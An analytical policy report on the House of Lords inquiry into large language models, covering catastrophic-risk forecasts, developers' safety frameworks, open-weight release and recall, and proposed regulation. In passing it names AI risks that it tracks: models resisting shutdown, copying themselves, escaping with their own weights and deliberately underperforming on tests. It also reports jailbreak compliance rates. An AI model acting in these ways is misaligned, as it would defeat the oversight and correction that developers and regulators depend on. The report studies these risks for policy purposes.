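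Dame Angela McLean, the Government's Chief Scientific Adviser, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that "we cannot have" warning signs "yet", because nobody had "an engineer's description" of the steps between the present and a catastrophe. McLean, who has worked on pandemics, could have set out in detail what would have to happen for the previous day's case of swine flu to become one, and each of those steps is something to watch for. No one had written an equivalent account for AI, and she expected the AI Safety Institute to begin one. She also wanted experiments that other scientists could reproduce, which she said was not yet a tradition in this field. She said measurement was better for misinformation, though she did not think people were very good at measuring the models' accuracy.

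The committee asked OpenAI in writing how credible the likelihood was of catastrophic risk involving "threat to life or financial instability", and whether "we have credible warning indicators for the next generation of models". OpenAI replied in seven paragraphs but did not estimate the likelihood or say whether such indicators existed. Much of the answer described its existing safety work, its voluntary commitments and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had just announced a $10 million fund for safety research.

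OpenAI accepted that the scale and severity of the risks would grow as models became more capable, particularly if a malicious person directed a model or the model itself was "not properly aligned with human values". Its evidence suggests that it could not yet offer indicators of these risks, as its evaluations for dangerous capabilities and the framework promised by its new Preparedness team were unfinished, and it called the underlying science "still nascent". It said that the AI Safety Institute could help to fill "this crucial gap".

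The submission did not identify the dangers OpenAI had in mind, although the company had already listed them in an update for the Bletchley summit. There it said it would track cybersecurity, persuasion, models that copy and adapt themselves, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Aleksander Madry of OpenAI gave United States senators a very similar list while OpenAI was still preparing the framework. The committee would have learned more from OpenAI's list than from the description of the industry fund.

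### OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI published the promised document, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December, 13 days after the submission. It is an early example of a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it will apply or the point at which it will stop. OpenAI graded risk in each of four categories as low, medium, high or critical. The two upper levels were as follows:

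| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Develops valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carries out an attack from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all kinds of software, or devises and carries out new attacks from a general goal |
| CBRN weapons | Lets an expert develop a novel threat, or someone with basic training create a threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone create a known one; or completes the process without human help |
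| Persuasion | Matches a person able to change opinion across a country | Convinces almost anyone to act against their own interest |
| Autonomy | Does open-ended AI engineering that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself, escapes with its own weights, or does AI research without people |

OpenAI planned to score each model twice. The first score measured what the model could do without safeguards, after specialists had adapted it for a particular kind of misuse. The second measured the risk that remained with safeguards in place. OpenAI would release a model only if its second score was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that score was high or lower. A model with dangerous abilities could therefore be sold if the safeguards were good enough, for instance if only trusted customers could use it. A high first score also required stronger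 security, to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights and running it without the safeguards.

The company intended to test its models throughout training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. The Preparedness team would report monthly to a Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and its board, and would include an "early warning" when it expected a risk to rise. The chief executive or a delegate would then decide what to do. The board could reverse the decision, but the advisory group could not block it.

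This answered part of the committee's question. OpenAI had now stated which abilities would alarm it and how it would respond, which was more than any developer had told the inquiry. It described its categories as a minimum set of "tripwires" for the catastrophes it could reasonably imagine. But it had not shown that the tripwires were in the right place, and it called the levels "speculative". The framework's scorecard was a mock-up. OpenAI printed the letter X in place of results for one sample test, which compared biologists using GPT and a search engine with biologists using only a search engine as both groups tried to write instructions for producing a dangerous agent.

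Even with a real score, the committee could not have judged how likely a disaster was, because that also depends on how many people want to cause one, what materials they can obtain and how good the defences are. The warnings would go to OpenAI's own managers and directors. The company promised outside audits and continued access for government testers, but it did not promise to alert a government when a model crossed a threshold. When the committee discussed catastrophic risk in its report about six weeks later, it quoted the submission of 5 December and did not mention the framework.

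### The forecast and the case against it

The committee concluded that catastrophic risks were "not likely within three years", though it could not rule them out as the next generation of models became clearer and open-access models spread. It said most of its evidence supported this view and cited OpenAI's submission among other sources, although OpenAI had given no estimate. Practical obstacles were a better reason for the conclusion. A would-be attacker with a chatbot would still need a laboratory, and research suggested that models could not yet improve themselves, copy themselves and attack computer systems with little human help. The Government had also judged that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025.

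The committee was more confident about existential risk, thinking it "almost certain" that none would materialise within three years and "highly likely" that none would within a decade. In its executive summary it called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and said they must not distract policymakers. It was more cautious in the chapter itself, where it acknowledged a remote chance, noted that some experts remain worried and told the Government to keep monitoring the subject. UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion*, a summary for the general public, says more bluntly that a "robot apocalypse is not likely".

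Two professors of computer science gave the committee much of its oral evidence on extinction. Phil Blunsom, who was also chief scientist of the developer Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models, and certainly none that called for a national response like those to nuclear proliferation or climate change. Stuart Russell partly agreed. He did not think LLMs were on the direct path to a superintelligent system, but considered them "a piece of the puzzle".

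Russell thought the main ability AI still lacked was long-term planning. AlphaGo beats people at the board game Go by looking 60 or more moves ahead, but a robot that sends its motors a thousand commands a second would cover less than a tenth of a second with that many steps. People plan in layers. They decide to attend a committee meeting, and only later decide which foot to move first. Russell said that many groups were trying to give machines this ability and making rapid progress. Some distinguished colleagues thought there might be as little as five years left to work out what to do. He was more conservative, but could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20 years. His evidence is compatible with the committee's three-year forecast, but it gives less support to the ten-year forecast and hardly justifies the word "exaggerated".

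Several witnesses objected instead that talk of extinction drew attention away from smaller harms already happening. Some critics added that such talk suited the largest companies. The objection about distraction is a reasonable argument about how ministers should spend their time, but it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

The committee's position on warning signs was harder to defend. It found "no warning indicators for a rapid and uncontrollable escalation of capabilities", called this an "intelligence blind spot" and then said there was "no cause for panic". Hansard records Lord Strasburger telling the House on 21 November 2024 that this had done little to reassure him. A forecaster can judge the next few years from what models do now and from the obstacles an attacker faces. This method works while progress is steady but fails when a model improves suddenly, which is when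 an indicator would be most useful. The committee could defend "not likely", but it had little basis for judging the size of the remaining risk.

The committee asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe and the warning indicators along them. This was essentially the description McLean had said was missing. The committee also asked the Government to publish a list of AI risks, aligned with its classified assessment of national security risks.

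Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, replied in April 2024. She said that a central team was running an AI Risk Register that covered both immediate and catastrophic risks, and was working to keep it consistent with the national security assessment (Donelan, 2024). The institute would first test models for misuse in cyber attacks and in biology and chemistry, for loss of control and for harm to society. An international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, would summarise the research. Donelan did not promise to publish the register or any warning indicators. She defined catastrophic risks only as those that could have "widespread and extreme impacts", without the committee's numbers.

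### Later frameworks

Other developers soon adopted the same approach. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with Critical Capability Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The framework proposed "early warning evaluations", tests designed to trigger an alert before a model reached a dangerous level, so that the company would have time to prepare. Google DeepMind aimed to run them each time the effective computing power behind its models had grown sixfold, and after every three months of further fine-tuning. OpenAI's trigger for computing power was stricter, at a doubling. Google DeepMind revised the framework in February 2025 and again that September, when it added a level for harmful manipulation and said more about models that might resist attempts to direct or shut them down.

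In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta described specific disastrous outcomes, such as the spread of a biological weapon, and asked whether its model would make one possible. If the model would uniquely enable such a disaster and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop development. If the model gave significant help without being decisive, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk. The framework covered only cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, so it included no warning signs for a model acting on its own. The word "uniquely" also made the threshold for stopping development hard to meet, because a developer can argue that a rival's model or a good textbook would have helped as much.

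In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The new version tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It reduces the four levels to two, High and Critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability now has to meet five criteria before OpenAI treats it as relevant. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address it through its rules for models and users. It classed nuclear and radiological threats, self-replication and deliberate underperformance in tests as "research categories", for which it was still developing threat models and evaluations.

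The narrower list was easier to test against, but some of the dangers the committee had heard about became research topics with no threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum, also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its safeguards for models at the Critical level, the highest on the scale.

By 2026 some of these policies also had to satisfy the law. In May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It continued to base its internal decisions on the Preparedness Framework. The Californian law's threshold for catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This is much lower than the threshold used by the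 committee, whose scale would class 50 deaths as a moderate event.

### The forecast tested, 2024 to 2026

The three-year forecast period ends in February 2027. No language model is publicly known to have caused an event in the United Kingdom that reached the committee's catastrophic level, so the forecast looks likely to hold. This is only modest evidence of good judgement, because even if the chance of a catastrophe had been one in five, "not likely" would have been accurate and three years without one would still have been the most probable result. Capabilities are a better test, because developers and the Government's testers have measured them repeatedly.

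Assessments of what models could do changed most in cybersecurity. In 2023 Anley described small gains for attackers. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024, and that it had tested the first model able to complete some expert-level tasks. OpenAI rated several later models High for cyber capability. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days.

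In the 2023 beta, the Critical level required a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", because OpenAI believed a model able to attack all software would "lead to catastrophe from unilateral actors". By 2026 the requirement was "many hardened real-world critical systems". The other route to the level, devising and carrying out a new kind of attack from a general goal, did not change. Within the committee's three years, OpenAI had reported that it might have built something close to what it had once associated with catastrophe. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that the model had the capability, and having a capability in a laboratory is different from carrying out an attack. Even so, such a capability is far from the minor-to-moderate harms that the committee expected to see first.

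The episode also shows how a warning indicator works in practice. OpenAI made the signal from its tests public the day after reaching its conclusion. In response to the signal, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

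But the warning came late. In the beta, OpenAI had promised forecasts because measures such as stronger security take time to build, and the safeguards were supposed to be ready by the time a model reached the level. In August 2026 the model already existed, and many tasks involving it had to stop while engineers moved them to safer systems. OpenAI also disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It was expanding that monitoring partly because of a separate security incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The new system added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitored. OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the current Preparedness Framework and that it would revise the framework.

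OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra about four weeks after the first announcement. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported that the company released it with a warning about its skill at cyber attacks. The release did not in itself break the framework, which has always allowed a dangerous model to go on sale with sufficient safeguards. OpenAI itself decided whether four weeks was long enough to build and test those safeguards.

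Evidence on biology moved in the same direction, though it is harder to interpret. In June 2025 OpenAI said its models were approaching the High level and described extra safeguards and tests. In July it treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as having reached that level, as a precaution and without definite proof that it could help a novice cause severe harm. The AI Security Institute reported in December that models were outscoring experts with doctorates on questions about laboratory problems. The committee had relied on the attacker's need for expertise, materials and facilities. Models have made expertise less of an obstacle, but they do not supply a pathogen or a laboratory, and written tests cannot measure how much a novice would achieve in practice.

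Russell suggested asking developers to guarantee that their systems would not replicate themselves, though he doubted that they could do so. In its report of February 2024, the committee noted research suggesting that such capabilities did not yet exist, although work on their components was under way. The institute has since tested some of the skills that replication would require, such as obtaining computing power and copying files to it. It reported that success rates rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, in controlled settings that were easier than the real world. OpenAI still listed self-replication among its research categories in April 2025, so a model could improve at it without crossing any threshold in the company's framework.

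## Open release, closed access and recalling an unsafe model

OpenAI was able to restrict work on Astra in August 2026 because the model's weights were on computers it controlled. A developer that has published its model's weights no longer has that option. In autumn 2023, the committee heard witnesses argue for and against publishing weights, and its chair asked whether a company could withdraw a model that turned out to be unsafe.

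### From closed to open

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report uses the term "open access" because people disagree about what "open source" means for an AI model. Open-source software comes with its source code, which any programmer can read and change. An LLM has more parts, which Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai listed for the committee on 8 November 2023: the training data, the training process, the model, its weights and the tests its developer used. A company can publish some of these and keep the others private. Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie pressed him for the minimum that would qualify a model as open, suggesting the source code and training data, but he would not name one. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face agreed that "open source" had no specific definition for language models.

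The committee reproduced Solaiman's scale of release methods, which she had published that February. Her examples below show how developers had released each model at the time.

| Form of release | Examples | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher | Read what the developer chooses to publish | Everything |
| Staged | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Use each version once it is out | The timing of later versions |
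| Hosted | Midjourney | Send requests through a website or app | Weights, filters and user accounts |
| Through an API, an interface for other software | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Build products on the model and test it in bulk | Weights, filters and customers' access |
| Downloadable | Meta's OPT | Run, study and retrain the model, and remove its safeguards | Licence terms, if it can enforce them |
| Fully open | BLOOM, GPT-J | All of that, and examine the data and code | Little beyond the licence |

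As a model's release becomes more open, control over risk falls and outsiders are better able to check the model. The largest change comes when people can download the weights, because the developer can no longer record or refuse their requests.

Publishing more of a model does not always help outsiders as much as the scale implies. Solaiman pointed out that a researcher without powerful computers may be unable to run a large model even if its weights are freely available. John McDermid, the York professor of safety-critical systems, wanted to know whether the training data resembled the cases a model would handle in use, because a mismatch could cause bias. He did not want to look at "2 million or 2 billion neuron weightings". A closed developer could answer his question about the data without releasing the model.

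### The case for openness

The Bishop of Leeds asked Rob Sherman of Meta whether open or closed models struck the better balance between innovation and risk. Sherman told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that very few companies could afford the data centres needed to build a large model, so publishing one gave small businesses and researchers an opportunity they would not otherwise have. He said a community would also improve the technology faster than the staff of a few firms. He added that much of the internet runs on open-source technology that people consider secure because it is open, and that governments and experts can hold developers to account more easily if they can see how models work. He acknowledged that Meta benefited too, because outsiders improved its technology and people used its services more when they had better tools for making content to share.

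Ben Brooks of Stability AI told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that small firms could adapt a published model and avoid development costs like those of GPT-4, which he put at something like $100 million. His own company had adapted Meta's Llama 2 within days of its release. He said the result was for a time the best-performing open language model, and that people downloaded it about 300,000 times in a month. The Government of Abu Dhabi had just funded an open model that he thought rivalled GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT. He also argued that a hospital or public agency using an open model could keep its data in-house instead of sending it to a company overseas. Access to open models mattered in the UK because, according to the committee's report, 88 per cent of the country's roughly 3,170 AI companies were small or very small.

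Sherman's security argument is his weakest, because repairing a model is different from repairing a program. When a web browser has a flaw, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines, correct them and send users an update. When an LLM gives a dangerous answer, it may be unclear which of its billions of weights produced it. The developer has to retrain the model or add a filter, and people who downloaded the earlier version may keep using it.

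Adriano Koshiyama of the audit firm Holistic AI had seen this happen with facial recognition. Academics had repeatedly shown that models on the code-sharing site GitHub were biased by race, gender and age, but he said nobody had fixed them and people were still using them in products. Openness had helped researchers find the bias, but nobody was responsible for correcting it. He said a company selling a closed system could pay for an independent test and accept liability if something went wrong. Draief replied that a few engineers in one part of the world would miss problems that a larger and more varied group would find. Both were probably right, since Draief was talking about finding faults and Koshiyama about fixing them.

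Sherman said Meta was "not dogmatic" about open source and had already decided against it in some cases, such as the voice technology it withheld. He wanted the committee to think of release as a continuum.

### The case for caution

Owen Larter of Microsoft, which owned GitHub and had published some of its own models, also praised open source. But he said "it may likely not be appropriate to open source" the next generation of highly capable models, which someone might use to carry out a cyber attack or to make a biological weapon more easily. He did not raise this objection to the open models already available in 2023.

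Google took a similar position. Zoubin Ghahramani told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that Google had built many open models but had good reasons to be cautious about some. He said it could give regulators and public bodies access to a model through an API without handing over the weights. He also argued that authors' copyright would be harder to protect if every developer published its weights, because people can do whatever they want with a model after an unregulated open release. Google DeepMind stated in written evidence that anyone can get around the safeguards of an openly available model and that "the proliferation of capabilities is irreversible".

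Stowell thought Meta and Microsoft had both moved towards a "mixed economy" of open and closed models from opposite starting points. Meta's Sherman and Microsoft's Larter both denied having changed their minds. Sherman accepted that some models should stay closed, and Larter accepted that most did not need to. They disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. Sherman wanted people to name a specific risk before they restricted a release, while Larter wanted developers to be careful about publishing any model that might be dangerous. Both companies also had commercial reasons for their views.

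Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Government's Frontier AI Taskforce, had given the most balanced account at the first hearing, on 12 September. He disliked the secrecy of closed models, whose training data the public could not examine, and feared that the companies selling them would use their income to stay ahead. But he warned against being ideological about openness. He noted that scientists do not publish everything about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and that they do this work in secure laboratories. He added that criminals had already retrained open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material.

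Brooks accepted that openness carried serious risks and thought it important to separate them. He saw an unreliable chatbot giving financial advice as a matter for the financial regulator. A powerful model that might help design a dangerous molecule needed thorough testing before release. Deliberate misuse of ordinary models fell between the two, and he could offer only layers of protection that made it harder. He conceded that nobody could take back a model once it was public.

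### The question about recall

At the hearing on 14 November, the Bishop of Leeds read Sherman and Larter Hogarth's remark that a closed system gives a government "something closer to an off switch". Sherman acknowledged that open source brought additional challenges and that developers therefore had to think carefully before releasing a model. He then said that people should be more concrete about the risks they had in mind, but he did not say what could serve as an off switch for an open model.

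Stowell returned to the subject a few minutes later. She said one of the witnesses had mentioned recalling unsafe models, although neither uses the word in the transcript before she does. She asked whether a company could stop people deploying a model that proved unsafe, or recall it "like any product recall".

Sherman said "it depends on what the technology is and how it is being used". He called careful thought before release the "primary forcing function" and said that much of the work after release fell to deployers. Meta had published a Responsible Use Guide with its Llama model, explaining how deployers could fine-tune it for a particular purpose and filter its output. Companies and governments could also rely on acceptable use policies, the law and the model's licence terms, he said.

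Every measure Sherman mentioned either comes before release or depends on the people who have the model, and none of them withdraws a model once it is released. He did not give the direct answer to Stowell's question, which was no for a model whose weights are public.

Stowell was short of time and asked to move on unless there was "something really exciting that is different" to add. Larter replied, "Please," and the committee went on to regulation. His silence is weak evidence of Microsoft's views, since she had discouraged him from speaking. But the committee missed a useful comparison, because Microsoft ran models for customers on its own computers and could have explained how it would switch one off.

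### What a recall would involve

The developer of a closed model can close particular accounts, or it can stop answering requests or restore an earlier version for every user at once. Products that businesses have built on the model may then stop working, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate. The developer would also operate Hogarth's off switch. The committee found no clear set of powers for the Government to make a company meet safety requirements before release, and few options for ordering a recall afterwards. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, suggested that the developer of a dangerous model might have broken some existing rule.

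Withdrawing downloaded weights is much harder. The developer can remove its own copy and ask other websites to do the same. Stowell had asked Solaiman about this the week before, after a copyright lawyer told the committee that an old model does not "evaporate" when its developer releases a new one. Solaiman replied that Hugging Face could take some model weights down from its platform. That would stop new downloads from the site but would not affect copies on people's own computers or versions that others had altered and renamed. Car recalls are easier because manufacturers have lists of owners to contact and most owners want their brakes repaired. The committee noted that no central register recorded where a model came from once it was released.

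The comparison with cars suggests that a recall might still partly work. If a model gave wrong medical advice, a hospital using it would want to install a corrected version if someone told it about the problem. But a criminal who had downloaded a model for its dangerous abilities would keep it. Recall could reduce the harm from accidents but would do little about deliberate misuse, which worried Larter most.

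In February 2023 Meta announced its first LLaMA model and offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a link to a full copy on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the weights continued to circulate. In June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risks.

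No member raised the leak with Sherman, who cited LLaMA as a success. He said that it had at first needed very significant computing capacity and that "by open sourcing it", Meta had allowed the community to make it run on a laptop. He did not mention that Meta had published LLaMA's code but restricted its weights. An independent programmer released software to run the model on a laptop about a week after the leak, when anyone could find the weights. The leak gave the public much of the benefit Sherman described, and it showed that Meta could not reverse even a limited release.

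To show how quickly open models were spreading, the committee's report states that some could be trained in six hours for a few hundred dollars. Its source is an article about Koala, a chatbot that researchers at Berkeley made by retraining LLaMA. The price covered only the retraining, not the far more expensive development of LLaMA itself. However, someone who wants to remove an open model's safeguards has to pay only for retraining.

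The committee accepted that hackers, spies or disgruntled employees could also leak or steal closed models. A developer that keeps its weights private can therefore withdraw an unsafe model only while those weights remain secure.

### The committee's conclusion and the Government's reply

The committee concluded that the UK would benefit most from a combination of open and closed technologies, and that new rules should not "stifle low-risk open access model providers". It also found a credible security risk from the uncontrolled spread of highly capable open models. It thought a complete ban would be disproportionate and probably ineffective, partly because many models would be hosted overseas, as the Royal Academy of Engineering had pointed out. The committee asked the AI Safety Institute to find ways of tracking models after release, to standardise their documentation and to review how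 far it was safe to publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model.

This position was reasonable, but it depended on someone being able to tell which open models were low-risk. Draief had warned that if testing became too onerous, only a few companies could afford to pass. Yet a regulator that skipped the tests to spare small developers might discover that a model had a dangerous ability only after thousands of people had downloaded it. The committee's approach works best if most models are plainly too weak to need extensive testing. Camrose seemed to think that was still true in 2023. He said that if open models could be frozen in their current state, the Government would be "very much in favour", and that he was concerned about the next generation.

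Donelan replied in April 2024 that openness was critical to scientific progress. She promised that any future measures against the risks of highly capable models would be "nuanced, targeted" and designed to avoid harming valuable open-source work. In a letter to Stowell on 16 May, Donelan (2024) wrote that the Government would promote open source "where it is safe to do so" and that the institute would also consider open-source systems. She did not explain in either statement who would decide what was safe. When the Lords debated the report that November, Lord Kamall set out the two sides again and asked the new Government for its current thinking, according to Hansard.

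### Open models since 2024

Meta's release policy became more open, then more restrictive. It had released Llama 2 for commercial as well as academic use, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission. In July 2024 it published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights, and Zuckerberg argued in an open letter that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In April 2026 the company launched a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights, and said it hoped to open later versions. Sherman's phrase "not dogmatic" had described the policy accurately. By then Meta was acting much as Larter had recommended, although a company can also keep a model closed to charge for it.

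OpenAI moved in the other direction in August 2025, when it published two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. (People can download an open-weight model, whether or not its developer also publishes the data and code.) Before the release, OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cyber attacks. They concluded that even then it did not reach the High level in the company's Preparedness Framework. This is a more informative test for an open model than checking how often it refuses harmful requests, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it in the same way.

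The committee predicted that open models would multiply but were unlikely to outclass the best closed ones within three years. That has held so far, but the gap is now small. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best released reasoning model on several mathematics and programming tests. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that the gap had narrowed over two years and that outside estimates put it at roughly four to eight months. If a similar delay applies to Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, people could download models with comparable skill at cyber attacks by the spring of 2027. Defenders would have until then to fix the weaknesses such models can find.

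Official bodies have examined the risks without recommending a general ban. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the President on telecommunications policy, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models. When its testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The American models included gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, so the difference reflects how DeepSeek trained its models more than open release. The test also measured only the safeguards present when the models were downloaded, and a determined user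 can remove these from any open-weight model.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so some researchers have tried to build in safeguards that still work afterwards. In August 2025 a team from the research group EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute removed documents about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model performed about as well as before on other subjects, and it resisted a substantial attempt to teach it the missing material. It could still use such information if someone supplied it in a request, so the method offers less protection against an attacker who already has the right documents.

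## Licences, assessments or sector rules: the regulation developers asked for

The four largest developers in the inquiry all supported some form of regulation, but they disagreed about what a company should have to do before it releases a model. Requirements before release matter more for AI than for most products because nobody can recall published weights. Microsoft wanted the state to license the most capable models. Meta wanted developers to assess their own models and keep records for a regulator. Google DeepMind preferred rules for particular uses. OpenAI supported regulation in general terms without saying what the law should require.

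### Microsoft's licences

Owen Larter told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 14 November 2023 that regulation should follow the structure of the technology, which he divided into applications, models and infrastructure. Applications are the products people use, such as Microsoft's Copilot or a system that helps decide who receives a loan. He wanted existing regulators to apply existing law to applications, sector by sector.

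He proposed licences for the other two layers. The developer of a highly capable model would have to show that it had tested and red-teamed the model thoroughly before release and dealt with the risks it found. It would also have to protect the model from theft and keep sharing information with governments. The operators of the supercomputers that train and run such models, including Microsoft, would also need a licence and would have to meet the highest security standards.

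Larter's reason was the risk of cyber attacks and biological weapons, which also made him wary of open release. Rules for applications do little about that risk, because someone who steals the model can use it without the application. He also wanted countries' rules to be compatible, and thought the UK could help with this as it had with financial regulation.

He limited the proposal to models more capable than those of 2023, so no product then on sale would have needed a licence. He did not say, and no member asked, who would issue the licences, what test results would be good enough or how long a decision might take.

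### Meta's alternative

Rob Sherman of Meta said he broadly agreed with Larter but objected to the licences. He thought companies like Microsoft and Meta could cope with advance approval, but the overhead would be too much for smaller ones, so licensing would limit competition. Baroness Harding of Winscombe asked him what an "upfront regime" without licences would look like. Sherman said the law would require companies to assess a model before deploying it and to document the assessment. Companies would have further duties if a model reached a certain threshold, but they would not have to ask the Government for permission. He said the EU was considering proposals of this kind.

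Harding suggested a comparison with company accounts, where companies have a standard way of showing that their figures are accurate and the Government does not approve every annual report. Sherman called this "exactly right". Companies would meet agreed standards and record how they had done so, and a regulator could "come behind" and check their work.

The comparison with company accounts makes Meta's scheme look stricter than it was. A large British company must have an independent auditor examine its accounts before it files them, and Sherman mentioned no auditor. A company can also correct its accounts after an inspector finds a mistake, but if an inspector finds a dangerous ability in a model whose weights are already public, it is too late to prevent its spread.

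Sherman's argument about cost applies partly to his own proposal. A small company would have to pay for tests under either scheme, and specialists in biological weapons or cyber security are expensive. Meta's scheme would spare it the application and the wait, which could be decisive for a start-up with a few months' money left. Sherman gave no estimate of either cost. He also spoke of "very clear standards that we have agreed on" without saying who would agree on them. The largest developers employed many of the people who understood the tests, so they would probably have a strong influence on the standards.

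### Rules for uses, and the complaint about the EU

Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee a week later that AI was "too important a technology not to regulate", and too important to regulate badly. He wanted regulators to deal with AI in their own sectors, because judging a self-driving car requires an understanding of transport and judging a medical tool requires an understanding of medicine. He said regulation should be proportionate to the risk, which he thought was smaller in entertainment, though not absent. He added that existing law covers many misuses of AI, although AI may allow people to commit them on a larger scale. His position was close to the Government's White Paper, and he welcomed the UK's approach.

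The main difficulty with sector rules is that products in many sectors may use the same model. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, told the inquiry that the White Paper focused on the use of AI and that regulators had limited capacity to address problems at their source. If a developer labels its training data badly, for example, bias may appear in a bank's lending tool, a recruiter's software and a hospital's records system, and three regulators would then encounter the same fault separately. The Royal Academy of Engineering pointed out that no regulator was directly responsible for some problems that affect every sector, including accuracy and bias.

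Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha also wanted regulators to look at uses, and he was more critical of regulating the technology itself. He complained that the EU was regulating a foundational technology for the first time, whatever its application, and placing a heavy burden on the companies that produced it. Europe was already third behind the United States and China, he said, and might end up buying their technology and adding a cookie notice. He accepted that some uses needed a lot of regulation, as medical devices do, but wanted start-ups in less critical fields to get started quickly.

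Andrulis had included the design of business processes among the uses that caused him little concern. Harding objected that people designing such processes had built in "huge amounts of bias and discrimination". Andrulis replied that he meant processes such as the steps a web shop follows to ship an order. If a process discriminates, he said, the organisation running it is responsible whether or not it uses AI. His point about responsibility is fair, but an organisation may be unable to find the bias in a model it cannot inspect, and he himself had complained that businesses depended on such models.

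His case against regulating models is strongest for harms that depend on where the model is used. An invented fact, for example, may be harmless in a game but dangerous in a clinic. His case is weaker for an ability such as finding flaws in software, because the model has that ability in any product, and usually only the developer can test for it before others have access.

### OpenAI's two priorities

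The committee asked OpenAI in writing whether it believed in further regulation and what form this should take. OpenAI answered that it was essential to develop regulations that "incentivize AI safety" while letting people enjoy the technology's benefits, and that countries should coordinate as far as possible. It supported policy work on the science of measuring dangerous capabilities, which would help policymakers decide which systems should face "heightened safety obligations". It also supported policy work on red teaming by independent experts, early enough for the developer to act on their findings before deployment.

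These were sensible priorities, since a law can hardly limit an ability that nobody knows how to measure. But "incentivize" could mean a tax credit, a condition in government contracts, liability for damage or a legal duty with fines. OpenAI did not mention a licence, a regulator's power or a penalty in its answer.

OpenAI had been more specific elsewhere. In May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency to the United States Senate. In July, Bloomberg reported on an internal policy memo in which OpenAI supported licences for advanced AI systems. The company left this position out of its evidence, but the committee knew of it, since its report cited the Bloomberg article in a footnote.

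### Which models the rules would cover

Licences, assessments and heightened obligations all need a rule for which models they cover. Sherman's remark that nobody could agree on what a frontier model is therefore counted against his own proposal as well as Larter's. He said defining thresholds for additional risk would be an important area of work.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee listed several possible measures in its report: a model's size, the computing power behind it, its cost, its general capability and its capability in a particular area of risk. It thought none was a perfect predictor. It said capability was probably the most important and the most challenging to use.

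Before training begins, developers can estimate how much computing power they will use, so a rule based on computing power lets them know their duties early. Such a rule may miss a small model trained to do one dangerous thing well. A rule based on capability addresses the danger more directly, but developers may have to run the tests to find out whether the law requires them.

Legislators have since relied heavily on computing power, but set different thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations normally falls into a stricter category. The threshold in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, is 10²⁶, ten times as high. A model between the two thresholds is normally subject to the EU's extra duties but is not a frontier model under California's law, so Sherman's complaint was still partly valid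 in 2026.

### A small company with a powerful model

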